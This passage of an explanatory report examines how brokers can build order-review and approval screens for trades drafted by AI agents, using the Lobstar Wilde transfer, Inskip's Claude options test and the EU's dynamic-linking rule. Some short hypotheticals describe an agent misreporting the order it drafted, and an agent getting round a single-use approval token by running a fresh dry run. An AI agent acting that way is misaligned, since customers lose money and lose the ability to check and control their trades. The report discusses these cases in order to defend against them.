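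These details may be hard to see even when the order contains them. In tastytrade's API, each leg, or part, of an order has four attributes: action, instrument type, quantity and symbol. The expiry and strike have no separate fields, so the symbol must contain both. In the standard US format, a USO call with a $130 strike that expires on 21 August 2026 is USO 260821C00130000. Replacing the C with a P turns it into a put, which gains when the price falls. A review that prints only this code shows the whole instrument, but few customers will check it character by character. "USO, 21 August 2026, $130 call, 100 shares per contract" is much easier to check.

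### Direction

The review should state whether the order is a buy or a sell and whether it opens, adds to, reduces, closes or reverses a position. "Sell 1 USO call" could describe two very different trades. If the customer already owns the call, the order closes that position, and the most they can lose is what they paid for it. If they don't own it, they take on an obligation to deliver 100 shares at the strike price if the buyer exercises the call, and their potential loss is unlimited unless they own those shares. Brokers label these trades "sell to close" and "sell to open", and the order review should too.

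The same problem can arise with ordinary shares. Suppose a customer's stop order sells all 100 of their Bank of America (BAC) shares in the morning. In the afternoon, the agent drafts another sale of 100, working from an old list of positions. If the account allows short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, the second sale leaves the customer short 100 shares. Adding "opening a short position" to the normal-looking "Sell 100 BAC" should make the customer stop before approving it.

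An order that is too large can also reverse a position. Someone who owns 100 shares and sells 150 closes the holding and opens a short position of 50. Interactive Brokers doesn't allow short selling in Autonomous Trading, so it should block such an order there.

Some common trading terms don't tell the customer whether they are buying or selling. "Close your Tesla position" means selling for someone who owns Tesla shares and buying for someone who is short. Rebalancing usually involves both. "Roll your option" means closing one contract and opening another, usually with a later expiry, and the customer needs to see both parts.

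With a spread, each leg needs its own direction. In a bull call spread, the customer buys the lower-strike call and sells the higher-strike call. If the AI swaps "buy" and "sell", the customer ends up betting against a rise. The two orders contain the same options in the same amounts, so a summary such as "USO call spread, 1 contract" would fit either one.

### Quantity

The review should show the quantity with its unit, the notional value (what the order is worth in money) and the position the customer will hold after the trade.

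A missing unit can greatly change the size of an order. If a share costs $40, "buy 500" could mean $500 worth, which is 12.5 shares, or 500 shares, which cost $20,000. The second order is 40 times larger, and at $400 a share it would be 400 times larger. The order review resolves the ambiguity if it shows "500 shares, about $20,000" instead of repeating "buy 500".

Professional traders have made similar mistakes. Mizuho Securities in 2005 and Citigroup in 2022 each sent an enormous order after a trader entered a number in the wrong field.

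Options are ordered in contracts, each normally covering 100 shares. An agent that turns "500 shares' worth of calls" into 500 contracts, instead of five, has ordered calls on 50,000 shares. Showing the total cost makes the error easy to see, because at $2 a share the order costs $100,000 instead of $1,000.

Percentages are just as easy to misread. In one of Interactive Brokers' sample prompts, the customer asks the AI to reduce an Apple position by 5%. For a customer with 200 shares, that means selling 10. If the AI instead reduces the position *to* 5% of its current size, it sells 190. "Reduce AAPL, 5%" is a poor summary because it could describe either order.

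In another sample prompt, the customer asks the AI to cut to 10% any stock that makes up more than 15% of the account's net liquidation value (roughly what the account would be worth if the customer closed every position). If the account is worth $100,000 and includes 100 shares at $200 each, that stock is 20% of the account, and the AI should sell 50 shares. If the AI instead cuts the holding by 10%, it will sell only 10 shares. The customer can see the mistake at once if the review shows that the holding would fall from 20% of the account to 18% instead of 10%.

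Some quantity errors are visible only when the customer sees several orders together. Interactive Brokers also suggests asking for equal-sized purchases of a list of stocks using no more than 10% of buying power. With $50,000 of buying power and five stocks, the customer presumably wants to spend $1,000 on each. An AI that applies the 10% to each stock will draft five orders of $5,000. None of them looks alarming on its own, so the review should also show the $25,000 total.

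Showing the resulting position can also reveal a duplicate order. If an agent repeats its order for 198 Bank of America shares, the second order review will look the same as the first unless it adds "You will own 396 shares".

### How Lobstar Wilde sent everything

In February 2026, the crypto bot Lobstar Wilde sent the wrong quantity of tokens in a transfer that no person reviewed. A man on X had asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, worth roughly $300, for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The bot often sent strangers small amounts of LOBSTAR, a token that other people had created and named after it, and it tried to do so again.

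Reports disagree about why an AI trading bot accidentally transferred its entire crypto holdings. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), in a summary labelled as AI-generated, attributes the transfer to a misreading, as does Finder. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, which suggests a decimal point error of three places.

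SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* details a different explanation from the bot's developer, Nik Pash. The token's creators had given the bot 5% of the total supply, about 52 million tokens. The bot's session later crashed because a tool name was too long, and the crash prevented the software from saving the bot's working memory. After Pash restarted it, the bot still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record that it already owned those tokens. It bought a small amount for the tip, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase, and sent them.

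Pash's explanation is the most convincing. A decimal error would multiply the intended tip by 1,000, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for the result to match the bot's entire holding. If the bot mistook its full balance for the amount it had just bought, the two would match. This explanation relies on Pash's own account, and some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. Still, the most likely cause is that the bot lost information about its existing holding, since it seems to have interpreted the request correctly.

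A reviewer would have needed to see the wallet's own figures, which would have shown 52 million tokens leaving and a balance of zero. A summary by the bot, such as "Send David the tokens I just bought", would have looked fine because it matched the bot's mistaken conclusion.

Showing the notional value would also have helped, even though the exact amount was uncertain. The bot put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, while SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 when he sold them within fifteen minutes, because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once. Even $40,000 was more than 100 times the intended tip.

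### Account

The review should name the account and its type, such as "taxable", "retirement" or "margin" (an account that lets the customer borrow from the broker). Otherwise, a customer can approve a trade they want without noticing that it will be placed in the wrong account.

In the Alphabet example, the account affects both the tax and what the customer can do with the money. In the United States, selling shares at a profit in a taxable account usually creates a tax bill, while selling them inside a retirement account usually doesn't. But the proceeds stay in the retirement account, and withdrawing them early generally triggers tax and a penalty. A customer who wanted $6,000 for a car would instead have $3,600 that they couldn't easily spend. Selling in the taxable account by mistake can be expensive too, because buying the shares back doesn't erase the taxable gain.

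Identifying the account matters more with agents because some trade in a separate account, as at Robinhood, or in a separate part of one, such as Interactive Brokers' AI Partition. At Webull, the agent connects to the customer's primary account, according to Finder. So "your account" might mean a small sum set aside for experiments or most of the customer's savings.

A separate account can also split a holding. Interactive Brokers lets customers move cash, but not existing shares, into the AI Partition. Suppose a customer owns 100 Apple shares in the main account and the AI buys 10 more in the partition. "Sell all my Apple" could then mean 110 shares, but an agent trading only in the partition can sell just 10. If the review describes the 10-share order as "Sell your entire Apple position", the customer may think they have sold everything while still owning 100 shares.

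The account is easy to leave off the review because it may not be a field in the order. The order and leg attributes that tastytrade lists for its API include price, quantity and symbol, but not the account. Customers with only one account won't miss it, but those with several need more than the last four digits of an account number, unless they remember which digits belong to, for example, their retirement account.

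## Order type, limit, duration and estimated cost

An order can have the right shares, quantity and account and still cost more than the customer expected, or never fill. The order type, the price limit and how long the order stays active determine which of these can happen. The customer also needs a cost estimate that fits the order.

### What each order type leaves uncertain

No ordinary order guarantees both a fill and a price. Stop and stop-limit orders may also never activate, because the share must first reach a set level called the stop price. A stop order then becomes a market order, and a stop-limit order becomes a limit order, according to the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for US investors.

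| Order type | What the customer knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Market | It should fill quickly during regular hours | The price |
| Limit | The worst possible price | Whether all, some or none of it fills |
| Stop | The price that triggers it | Whether it triggers, and the price if it does |
| Stop-limit | The trigger and the worst possible price | Whether it triggers, and whether it then fills |

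Suppose a customer owns 198 Bank of America shares and wants to sell if they fall to $48. Bad news comes out overnight and the shares open at $45. A stop order sells them at about $45, which brings in about $594 less than a sale at $48. A stop-limit order with a limit of $47.50 doesn't sell them, so the customer still owns them if the price falls to $40.

"Sell 198 BAC, stop $48" could describe a stop order or a stop-limit order. The order review should add "then sell at any price" for a stop order, or "then sell only at $47.50 or better" for a stop-limit order.

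Brokers also differ in whether they use the last trade or quotes to decide that a share has reached the stop price, according to the SEC. If the last trade was at $48.10 but the highest bid has dropped to $47.90, a $48 sell stop might trigger at a broker that uses quotes but not at one that uses the last trade.

With a trailing stop, the stop price moves. In the SEC's example, a customer sets a stop $1 below the market price when a share trades at $22. When the share rises to $24, the stop rises to $23, and it stays there when the share price falls. At approval, the review should show both the $1 distance and the current stop price of $21.

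### How a $5,000 estimate becomes a $5,180 purchase

Suppose an agent drafts a market order for 500 shares of a small company. Sellers are offering only 200 shares at the best price, so the order has to buy the rest from sellers who want more:

| Shares bought | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $10.00 | $2,000 |
| 200 | $10.40 | $2,080 |
| 100 | $11.00 | $1,100 |
| 500 | $10.36 on average | $5,180 |

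A screen that multiplies 500 by the best price shows an estimate of $5,000. The customer pays $5,180, 3.6% more, even if no seller changes a price in the meantime.

With a limit of $10.10, the order buys the 200 shares at $10.00 for $2,000 and stays open for the other 300, which the customer may never get. But the review can give a maximum cost instead of an estimate, because 500 shares at $10.10 or less can't cost more than $5,050 before fees.

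A limit only helps if it's close to the market price. If the AI sets it at $11.00, the order buys all 500 shares for $5,180, the same as the market order. The review should show how far the limit is from the current price, for example "$11.00, 10% above the lowest ask".

The difference is usually tiny for 198 shares of a large bank, but it matters more for small companies, many options and very large orders.

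Software can estimate better if it has access to the order book, the list of prices and quantities that buyers and sellers are offering. Inskip found that an agent at Robinhood can read live order books for up to four stocks at a time. From the book above, it could calculate the $5,180. That figure could still be wrong if another buyer took the 200 cheapest shares first. The order would then need 200 shares from sellers asking $11.00 or more, in addition to the 300 still on the list.

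### How long the order stays active

The 300 waiting shares might wait until this afternoon or for months, depending on the order's duration. The SEC describes several instructions that would treat the 500-share order very differently. With the same $10.10 limit, and no change in the shares on offer, they would work like this:

| Instruction | Shares bought immediately | What happens to the rest |
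|---|---|---|
| Day | 200 | 300 wait until regular trading ends that day |
| Good-til-canceled | 200 | 300 wait until they fill, the customer cancels, or the broker's time limit runs out |
| Immediate-or-cancel | 200 | The order for the other 300 ends |
| Fill-or-kill | 0 | The order for all 500 ends |
| All-or-none | 0 | All 500 wait until the whole order can fill |

An order normally lasts for the day if nobody chooses a duration. That's a sensible default for an AI-prepared order, because an order the customer has forgotten can't fill weeks later. But it can remove protection that the customer expects to keep. Inskip reports that orders in Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading expire at the end of the day. An agent therefore has to place a protective stop again every trading day, and if it loses its connection overnight, the customer has no stop in the morning.

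"Expires" can also refer to several dates. In Inskip's USO options test, the draft expired after seven days, the options expired on 21 August, and the order would have had its own duration once she submitted it. A review that shows only "Expires 21 August" leaves out how long the order will stay open.

Some approvals cover several orders with different durations. *Orders*, a documentation page for an unofficial tastytrade programming kit, shows an order to buy one Apple share at $180, followed by two sell orders, one at $200 to take a profit and one with a stop at $160. The purchase is a day order, but both sell orders are good-til-canceled. A customer shown only "Buy 1 AAPL at $180, today only" would not see the two sell orders, which could remain active for months.

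Duration can also depend on whether the order includes a fraction of a share. Robinhood generally cancels such an order if it hasn't filled within five minutes of becoming eligible to trade, according to Robinhood's *Limit order*. A limit order for 12.5 shares may therefore end long before a similar order for 12.

Finally, the review should state whether the order can trade outside regular hours, which in the US run from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time. Robinhood's *Market order* explains that a market order placed outside those hours waits for the start of the next regular trading day. If a customer approves one on Friday evening, it will normally trade on Monday morning. An estimate based on Friday's closing price could be badly wrong after a weekend of news, so "Will trade at Monday's opening price, whatever that is" describes the order much better than "Market order, about $5,000".

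Robinhood accepts limit orders in extended hours. The limit matters more then because there are usually fewer buyers and sellers. A customer who wants to trade in the evening has to request extended hours as well as a limit price. The SEC warns that an ordinary day order generally won't carry over into the evening session.

### When a market order was really a limit order

An order review can show the order type the customer chose and still be wrong about how the order will behave. In March 2025, FINRA ordered Robinhood Financial to pay $3.75 million to customers over collaring, its practice of converting market orders into limit orders. FINRA found that Robinhood had given customers inaccurate or incomplete information about the practice. The money was for certain customers whose collared orders were canceled and who got a worse price when they re-entered them.

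Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the charges. The settlement also included a $26 million fine for Robinhood Financial and Robinhood Securities. The fine covered many other violations, including weak controls against money laundering, so it doesn't measure the harm from collaring.

The practice had a reasonable purpose. *FINRA fines Robinhood*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, explains that Robinhood wanted to avoid fills at prices far from what customers expected and to keep them within their buying power. In the 500-share example, a 5% collar would set a limit of $10.50. The order would buy 400 shares for $4,080 and leave out the 100 most expensive ones, which many customers would prefer.

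A customer who places a market order expects it to fill, but a price collar can prevent that. SteelEye's *Robinhood Fine*, a summary by a compliance software company, gives the example of a $100 share with a collar that caps the purchase price at $105. If the customer places the order in the evening and the share opens at $106, a true market order would buy at about $106, but the collared order wouldn't fill. If the customer notices an hour later and buys at $109, the collar has cost them about $3 a share.

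Robinhood also recalculated some collars before sending the orders to market, which SteelEye reports it didn't disclose. Recalculating could lower the limit but not raise it. If the $100 share had dropped to $97, the new limit would be $101.85 (5% above $97). If the price then rebounded to $103, it would be above the new limit, although the original $105 limit would have allowed the purchase.

Willkie's *FINRA announces $29.5 million settlement with Robinhood to resolve AML program deficiencies* (2025) reports that more than 8.7 million collared market orders didn't fill or were canceled between August 2016 and June 2021. Most of those probably cost the customer little or nothing, since the $3.75 million comes to about 43 cents per order.

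These orders went wrong without an AI, but an agent would make the problem harder to notice because it would send "market" to the broker, get "market" back and tell the customer it had placed a market order. An accurate review would show "Market order with a maximum price of $10.50; may not fill completely".

### What the cost estimate should include

A cost estimate is hard to judge without the source and time of the price. If the small company's shares last traded at $9.90, the broker could estimate the cost of the 500-share order at $4,950 from that price, $5,000 from the lowest ask or $5,180 from the order book. All three calculations are correct, but only the order-book estimate accounts for the size of the order. A quote can also go out of date while the customer is reading, so the review needs to show when the price was quoted.

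Fees and taxes can matter more than the price difference, especially for foreign shares. Suppose an American customer buys 100 Shell shares in London at 2,700 pence each, for £2,700. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30, that's $3,510. The UK generally charges a 0.5% tax on share purchases, which adds $17.55, and a broker that charges 0.5% to convert dollars into pounds adds another $17.55. The total is $3,545.10 before commission and any exchange fees, about $35 more than an estimate of "$3,510, commission-free" would show.

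If the customer has a margin account, the review should also show how much of the purchase would be borrowed. A customer with $6,000 in cash can approve a $10,000 purchase and borrow the other $4,000 without realizing it. Inskip lists Interactive Brokers' margin rates as 4.14% to 6.14%. At the higher rate, the loan would cost about $246 a year. The customer could also lose more than the $6,000 they put in.

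Brokers sometimes set aside more buying power than an order is likely to use, so the amount reserved can differ from the estimated cost. Robinhood's *Stop order* explains that the broker reserves an extra 5% or 10% for stop orders to buy, depending on the order's duration and when the customer enters it. The broker might therefore reserve $5,500 for a $5,000 order. If the review shows only $5,500, the customer can't tell how much of it is the expected cost.

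The last figure is the maximum loss, which can't always be calculated. Someone who buys shares with cash can lose the full purchase price plus fees. If the customer is selling a call without owning the shares, the review should show "Maximum loss: unlimited" instead of leaving the field empty. A stop doesn't limit the loss to the planned amount. In the Apple example, the planned loss is $20 a share, but if the stock closes above $160 and opens the next morning at $150, the stop sells at about $150 and the loss is about $30 a share.

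### What a dry run returns

Brokers calculate some of these figures during a dry run. *Orders* includes a full example, in which a program asks to buy five USO shares at a limit of $10 each. The response contains:

- a commission of zero and a clearing fee of $0.004
- an increase of $125 in the margin requirement
- a drop in buying power from $1,000 to $874.996
- the account number, ticker, direction, quantity, order type and duration
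- a warning that the order will begin working in the next valid session, which suggests the market was closed

According to the page, programs typically use this response to build a confirmation screen. It's a good basis for one, but it lacks a market quote, an estimated fill price and a maximum loss. Its only time stamp is 1 January 1970, a placeholder computers use when a date is missing. The broker or the AI program has to add the missing figures, and if the AI adds them, the customer is again relying on the AI's arithmetic.

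The example also appears to contain a mistake. The program's order is priced at $10 a share, but the price in the response is $50. A comment in the code describes $50 as the total for five shares, but an order worth $50 shouldn't need $125 of margin. At $50 a share, the order would be worth $250, and $125 is half of that, the usual US requirement for buying shares on margin. The response probably came from an older version of the example with a different price.

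On a confirmation screen, "Price: $50" could mean the price of one share or of the whole order. This ambiguity would be easy to miss, so the review should label the price "per share" or "total".

The programming kit uses negative numbers for money the customer pays and positive numbers for money the customer receives. That works for software, but a customer checking the price of an options spread is less likely to misread "You pay $2.80 per share" than "−2.80".

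An empty list of warnings can also mislead, because it might mean that the order passed every check or that some checks never ran. tastytrade's MCP server handles this well because, according to Inskip, each result lists the checks that didn't run.

### The $2.80 options spread

In Inskip's USO test, Claude drafted a bull call spread that bought a call with a $130 strike and sold one with a $140 strike. The limit was $2.80 per share, or $280 for one spread. The maximum loss and gain follow from what the spread is worth when the options expire:

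| USO price at expiry | Value of the spread | Gain or loss before fees |
|---|---|---|
| $130 or less | $0 | Loss of $280 |
| $132.80 | $280 | None |
| $135 | $500 | Gain of $220 |
| $140 or more | $1,000 | Gain of $720 |

The spread can't be worth more than $1,000 at expiry because the call Inskip would sell cancels out any gain from the share price rising above $140. Subtracting the $280 cost leaves a maximum gain of $720.

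The customer can also lose more than the $280 maximum if one option is exercised and the other expires. If USO closes at $135 on expiry day, the $130 call is normally exercised automatically while the $140 call expires worthless. The customer then buys 100 USO shares for $13,000. Expiry day is a Friday, so the shares could fall well below $130 before the customer can sell them on Monday. Selling the whole spread before it expires avoids this risk.

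Claude's limit was higher than both prices it had quoted, $2.77 for 14 August and $2.79 for 21 August. Offering slightly more is a normal way to improve the chance of a fill, and here it added only $1 to the cost of the chosen spread. But Inskip points out that Claude based its figures on a price it wasn't proposing to pay. The review should calculate the maximum loss and gain from the limit, so that they match the order.

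Claude's larger mistake was to describe the later expiry as an extra week for the same cost. If USO reaches $140 on 13 August, the extra week makes the customer's position worth less, because it adds more value to the $140 call they have sold than to the $130 call they own. Assuming USO's volatility stays at the 59% Claude had found, a standard option-pricing formula values the $130 call at about $10.00 and the $140 call at about $1.70 with one day left, a difference of $8.30. With eight days left, the values are about $11.30 and $4.90, a difference of $6.40, close to Inskip's own estimate of $6.30.

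On Inskip's figures, a customer who paid $2.80 could sell the earlier spread for a $550 profit and the later one for $350. The customer gets the full $720 maximum only at expiry. A review that shows "maximum gain $720" should include that condition, or the customer may expect $720 as soon as USO reaches $140.

If USO takes until 20 August to reach $140, the later spread's extra week lets it make money after the earlier one has expired. That could be a good reason to choose the later spread, but Inskip had told Claude that she expected the rise within two weeks.

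She also criticizes Claude for calculating that $140 was about 0.8 standard deviations away without converting this into odds, which she puts at roughly one in five. That's the chance that USO ends the two weeks above $140. The chance that it touches $140 at any point in that time is about twice as high under the same simple assumptions. This matters because a customer can sell the spread on the day USO reaches that price.

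### Whether to show the AI's reasoning

The USO draft showed the expiry date correctly, but Claude had chosen that date partly for a bad reason. This is a good argument for including the AI's reasoning in the order review.

But copying the AI's explanation into the review could make things worse. Inskip warns that flawed reasoning sounds just as confident as sound reasoning. Claude gave both a good reason and a bad one for the later date, and a customer who checked the good reason might well trust both. A long explanation also distracts from the quantity and price, and it may not reflect how the model made its choice.

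A better option is to show which fields the AI chose and compare the most important choice with its main alternative in dollars. For example, "This spread would be worth about $630 if USO reaches $140 on 13 August; the 14 August spread would be worth about $830" makes the mistake fairly obvious, even to someone who knows little about option pricing. The broker's software should calculate these figures, because an AI that has misunderstood the trade may get them wrong too. A link can provide the full explanation for customers who want it.

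Brokers may not know whether the customer or the AI chose an order's expiry date. The tool call includes the date but not who chose it, so the AI program would have to send that separately, and the broker couldn't verify it. Even an unverified label such as "chosen by the AI" gives the customer a reason to look more closely at a date they never mentioned.

### A complete order review

This example uses the order from the USO test and Interactive Brokers' listed commission of $0.65 per contract. The account, buying power, quote time, duration and $0.10 in other fees are made up. So is the split between the customer's choices and the AI's, except for the expiry date.

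| Field | What the customer sees | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Individual taxable account, "Main investing", ending 4821 | Customer |
| Instrument | Options on United States Oil Fund (USO), in US dollars, 100 shares per contract | Customer |
| Option expiry | 21 August 2026 | AI |
| Buy to open | 1 call, $130 strike | AI |
| Sell to open | 1 call, $140 strike | AI |
| Position after the trade | 1 bull call spread, which gains if USO rises; you own none now | Broker |
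| Order type | Limit: pay $2.80 or less per share for both options together; may not fill | AI |
| Order duration | Today, regular hours only; cancels at the close if unfilled | Broker default |
| Current price | $2.79 per share, from the broker's live quote at 10:42:15 a.m. New York time | Broker |
| Maximum price of the options | $280.00 | Broker |
| Commission | $1.30 for two contracts | Broker |
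| Exchange and regulatory fees | $0.10, estimated | Broker |
| Currency conversion | None; the account and the options are both in US dollars | Broker |
| Maximum total cost | $281.40 | Broker |
| Buying power | Falls from $5,000.00 to $4,718.60; no borrowing | Broker |
| Maximum loss | $281.40, if USO is at $130 or less at expiry | Broker |
| Maximum gain | $718.60, if USO is at $140 or more at expiry | Broker |
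| Risk at expiry | If USO closes between $130 and $140, you may have to buy 100 shares for $13,000 and could then lose more than $281.40 | Broker |
| Main alternative | The 14 August spread, at about $2.77 per share. If USO reaches $140 on 13 August, that spread would be worth about $830 and this one about $630 | Broker |
| Checks | Passed: available funds, options permission, position limits. Not checked: whether this order matches what you asked the AI to do | Broker |

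## Whether the screen shows the order that will be sent

A customer can check every line of an order review and still end up with a different trade. To prevent this, a broker has to build the screen from the order it has stored, cancel the approval if anything in that order changes, and let each approval release only one order, once. Leaving out any of these causes its own kind of error, as the order for 198 Bank of America shares at $50.50 shows:

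| What the broker leaves out | What the customer approves | What reaches the market |
|---|---|---|
| A screen built from the stored order | The AI's summary, "Buy 198 BAC at $50.50" | The stored order, which is for 1,980 shares |
| Cancelling the approval after a change | The stored order for 198 shares | The same order after the agent has changed it to 1,980 shares |
| One order per approval | The stored order for 198 shares | Two orders for 198 shares each |

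### Where the screen gets its information

An agent usually describes an order twice, once to the broker as a set of fields and once to the customer as a message in the chat. The two can differ. In the Alphabet example, the agent might draft a sale of 12 shares and then tell the customer it has prepared a sale of 20. If the confirmation screen repeats the agent's message, it will also show 20 shares, and the customer can't detect the mismatch by reading it carefully.

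The broker's own software should therefore generate the screen from the stored fields. At Interactive Brokers, the AI's description of the trade stays in the chat, where it can't replace the figures on the order ticket.

Software has to translate the codes in the stored order into words on the screen. In an order for a USO call, for example, the C in the symbol becomes "call". If a bug made the screen show "put", the customer would approve a put and get a call, even though nobody had changed the order. Brokers should test this translation and save a copy of the words each customer saw, which would also help settle disputes.

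In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a crypto exchange, after authorised signers approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented. AI didn't prepare that transaction, and few retail customers face such skilled attackers. But having several signers didn't protect Bybit, because they all relied on false information. Another approver only helps if that person can see the transaction through a separate system that reads the transaction itself and displays it in understandable terms.

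For a retail customer, the separate system could be the broker's app on a phone that the agent can't control. A confirmation page in a browser that the agent can operate is a weaker check.

### How to bind an approval to one order

Binding is a technical link that makes an approval valid only for the exact order on the screen. For the Bank of America order, it would work like this:

1. The broker stores the order with every field filled in, including defaults such as "day order".
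2. It computes a fingerprint of those fields. This can be a hash, like the one in tastytrade's token.
3. It shows the customer the stored fields.
4. When the customer approves, it records who approved, when, and the fingerprint of the order on the screen.
5. Just before sending, it computes the fingerprint again from the order that is about to leave. If the two match and nobody has used the approval yet, the broker marks it as used and sends the order. Otherwise, it stops and asks the customer again.

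tastytrade's server makes a similar comparison, but here the fingerprint belongs to a person's approval instead of a dry run that the agent did by itself.

The fingerprint protects only the fields it covers. If the broker leaves out the account, an agent could move an approved sale from the taxable account to the retirement account without cancelling the approval. The fingerprint also needs to cover attached orders, such as a stop that becomes active after a purchase. The broker needs to fill in defaults before the customer sees the order, or it could add "good-til-canceled" afterward. The software also needs a standard way of writing numbers, since $50.5 and $50.50 are the same price but produce different hashes.

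The final comparison also has to come after any changes the broker makes. Robinhood's price collars turned market orders into limit orders after customers had entered them, so a fingerprint check before the conversion would not have detected the change. A broker that wants to keep a collar can include it in the stored order and show the customer the maximum price.

Customers can still edit a draft. The broker simply computes the fingerprint from the edited version, which is the one the customer approves.

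### The European rule for payments

European law already requires this kind of link for many online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) calls it dynamic linking. Under Article 5, a bank or other payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee (the person receiving the money), then generate an approval code specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

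Suppose a customer in Spain approves a transfer of €200 to a plumber. If malicious software changes the amount to €2,000 or replaces the plumber's account with a thief's, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank has to refuse it. The bank also has to protect the information on the customer's screen. Otherwise, the thief could display the plumber's name while the customer approved a payment to the thief's account.

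The regulation governs payments, not securities orders. It covers a transfer of €10,000 from a bank to a broker, but it doesn't require the broker to link an approval to the separate step of buying shares with that money.

Copying the rule word for word wouldn't be enough for securities. An amount and a payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an order has many more fields. For example, a code tied only to the amount would be valid for both the Bank of America purchase, which costs $9,999 at its limit price, and an order for 9,999 shares of a company trading at $1.

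The regulation is more useful as a model for orders whose final cost nobody knows in advance. When a hotel blocks money on a guest's card before the final bill, the regulation requires the code to match the amount the payer agreed to block. A broker could likewise tie approval of a market order to a maximum cost. For the 500 shares of a small company, a maximum of $5,200 would allow the $5,180 purchase but stop the order if the cheapest sellers disappeared and the total rose to $5,600.

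The regulation also allows people to start and approve a payment on the same phone, as long as the provider reduces the risk of tampering. The required measures include separate secure environments on the device and checks that nobody has altered the software. Brokers should consider similar measures for customers whose AI agent can operate the phone they use for approvals.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current payment law, but dynamic linking will probably remain. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) still requires providers to link remote payments to a specific amount and payee. The details could change, because the text also requires the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the current technical rules, to draft new ones within a year of the law taking effect.

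The new text also has an exemption that resembles a standing permission. A payee can request repeated transfers without a new approval each time, even if the amounts vary, but only under an agreement that specifies the frequency, the amounts and when the amounts can vary. The payer must authenticate when setting up the agreement. By that standard, "buy $100 whenever the stock drops 2%" would be incomplete, because it doesn't limit how often the agent can buy.

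The new law isn't in force yet. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and the European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Most provisions would apply from late 2028 or 2029.

Dynamic linking doesn't check whether the payer chose the right payee. A separate check compares the payee's name with the account number, and the new law will extend it to more transfers, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Brokers could use a similar check for tickers. If a customer asked for Ford Motor and the AI agent drafted an order for FORD, the broker could compare the names and warn the customer, provided the agent passed on the original request.

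### When a good order gets old

An order can become a bad idea without changing at all. Its fingerprint still matches, so binding doesn't detect the problem.

In Inskip's USO test, the draft lasted seven days. At Interactive Brokers, customers approve and submit an order at the same time, so an approval has little time to become outdated. But a customer can still open a draft on the sixth day and submit it with the limit price Claude chose on the first.

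In this table, the first column of figures comes from Inskip's test. The other prices are made up to show what could happen six days later:

| | At drafting | If USO falls | If USO rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| USO price | $127.66 | $122.00 | $135.00 |
| Price of the spread, per share | $2.79 | $1.80 | $4.30 |
| The $2.80 limit compared with that price | $0.01 above | $1.00 above | $1.50 below |
| What the limit now does | Allows the customer to pay $1 extra per spread | Allows the customer to pay $100 extra per spread | Probably prevents a fill |

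If USO falls, the limit barely protects the customer. The order might still fill near $1.80, but if the only seller is asking $2.60, the customer will pay that. The reason for the trade is also weaker, because USO now has to rise 14.8% in the remaining eight days to reach $140, compared with 9.7% in two weeks originally.

The main danger is that most of the order review would look the same as before, including the account, strikes, expiry date, limit and maximum loss. The broker therefore has to get a new quote each time the customer opens the draft and point out the difference, for example "The limit is 56% above the current price. It was less than 1% above when the AI drafted this order." Inskip found that Interactive Brokers asks customers to review the limit before they submit, which is the right time to show this comparison.

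A time limit alone doesn't solve the problem, since a price can move more in ten minutes after an earnings report than in a quiet week. A broker should ask for a new review if any of these things happen before it sends the order:

- The price moves by more than a set amount. This could be 1% for a large company's shares and more for an option, whose price normally moves further.
- The customer's position or cash changes. A purchase that the customer could pay for on Monday might require a loan on Thursday.
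- The security itself changes. After a two-for-one stock split, a customer with 100 shares has 200, so a draft to sell 50 of them would sell a quarter of the holding instead of half.
- The approval reaches its own time limit. A few minutes should be enough during market hours if the broker is ready to send the order.

The price trigger matters most for market orders. Brokers shouldn't set it too tightly, or customers will have to approve the same order over and over and may stop reading.

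Once the broker sends an order, only a change to the order requires a new approval, however long it stays in the market. A customer who approved a good-til-canceled order has already agreed to let it wait.

### One approval, two orders

If the connection drops and an agent gets no reply to an approved order, it can't tell whether the order failed or only the reply did. Retrying is sensible for a price quote, but resending an order risks placing two orders on one approval.

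tastytrade's *Idempotency & retries* warns developers about this problem. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and placing an order through tastytrade's ordinary API isn't. The guide tells developers to give each intended order a unique identifier. If the reply doesn't arrive, the program should search the account for that identifier before it sends anything again.

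This works only if the program follows the instructions, because tastytrade stores the identifier but doesn't reject a second order that has the same one. The first order could also take a short time to appear in the account, and a program that searches too soon would find nothing and send the order again.

tastytrade's MCP server provides more protection, since its single-use token makes an exact repeat of the call fail. But an agent might respond to the failure by doing another dry run, which gives it a new token for the same purchase. If each order needed its own approval from a person, the second one would have to wait for the customer.

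The broker also has to check an approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could accept two copies of a request that arrive at almost the same moment. When a repeat arrives, the broker should reply with the status of the original order, such as "filled, 198 shares", because an error message might lead the agent to try to place the order another way.

A broker that accepts only drafts can still end up with duplicates. If the agent retries, the customer might find two identical Bank of America drafts and submit both. Showing the position after the trade may not help, because each draft would show "You will own 198 shares" until one of them fills. The review also has to count other drafts and working orders: "You have another draft for the same trade. If both fill, you will own 396 shares."

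The review should also account for partial fills. Suppose 120 of the 198 shares have traded and the agent proposes raising the limit to $50.80 for the rest. The customer has to approve the new price, and the review should show the remaining 78 shares as the quantity. If the agent cancels the old order and places a new one for the full 198, the customer could end up with 318. tastytrade tells developers to check an order's current status before retrying a cancellation or replacement, since the order may have filled in the meantime.

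### One click for many orders

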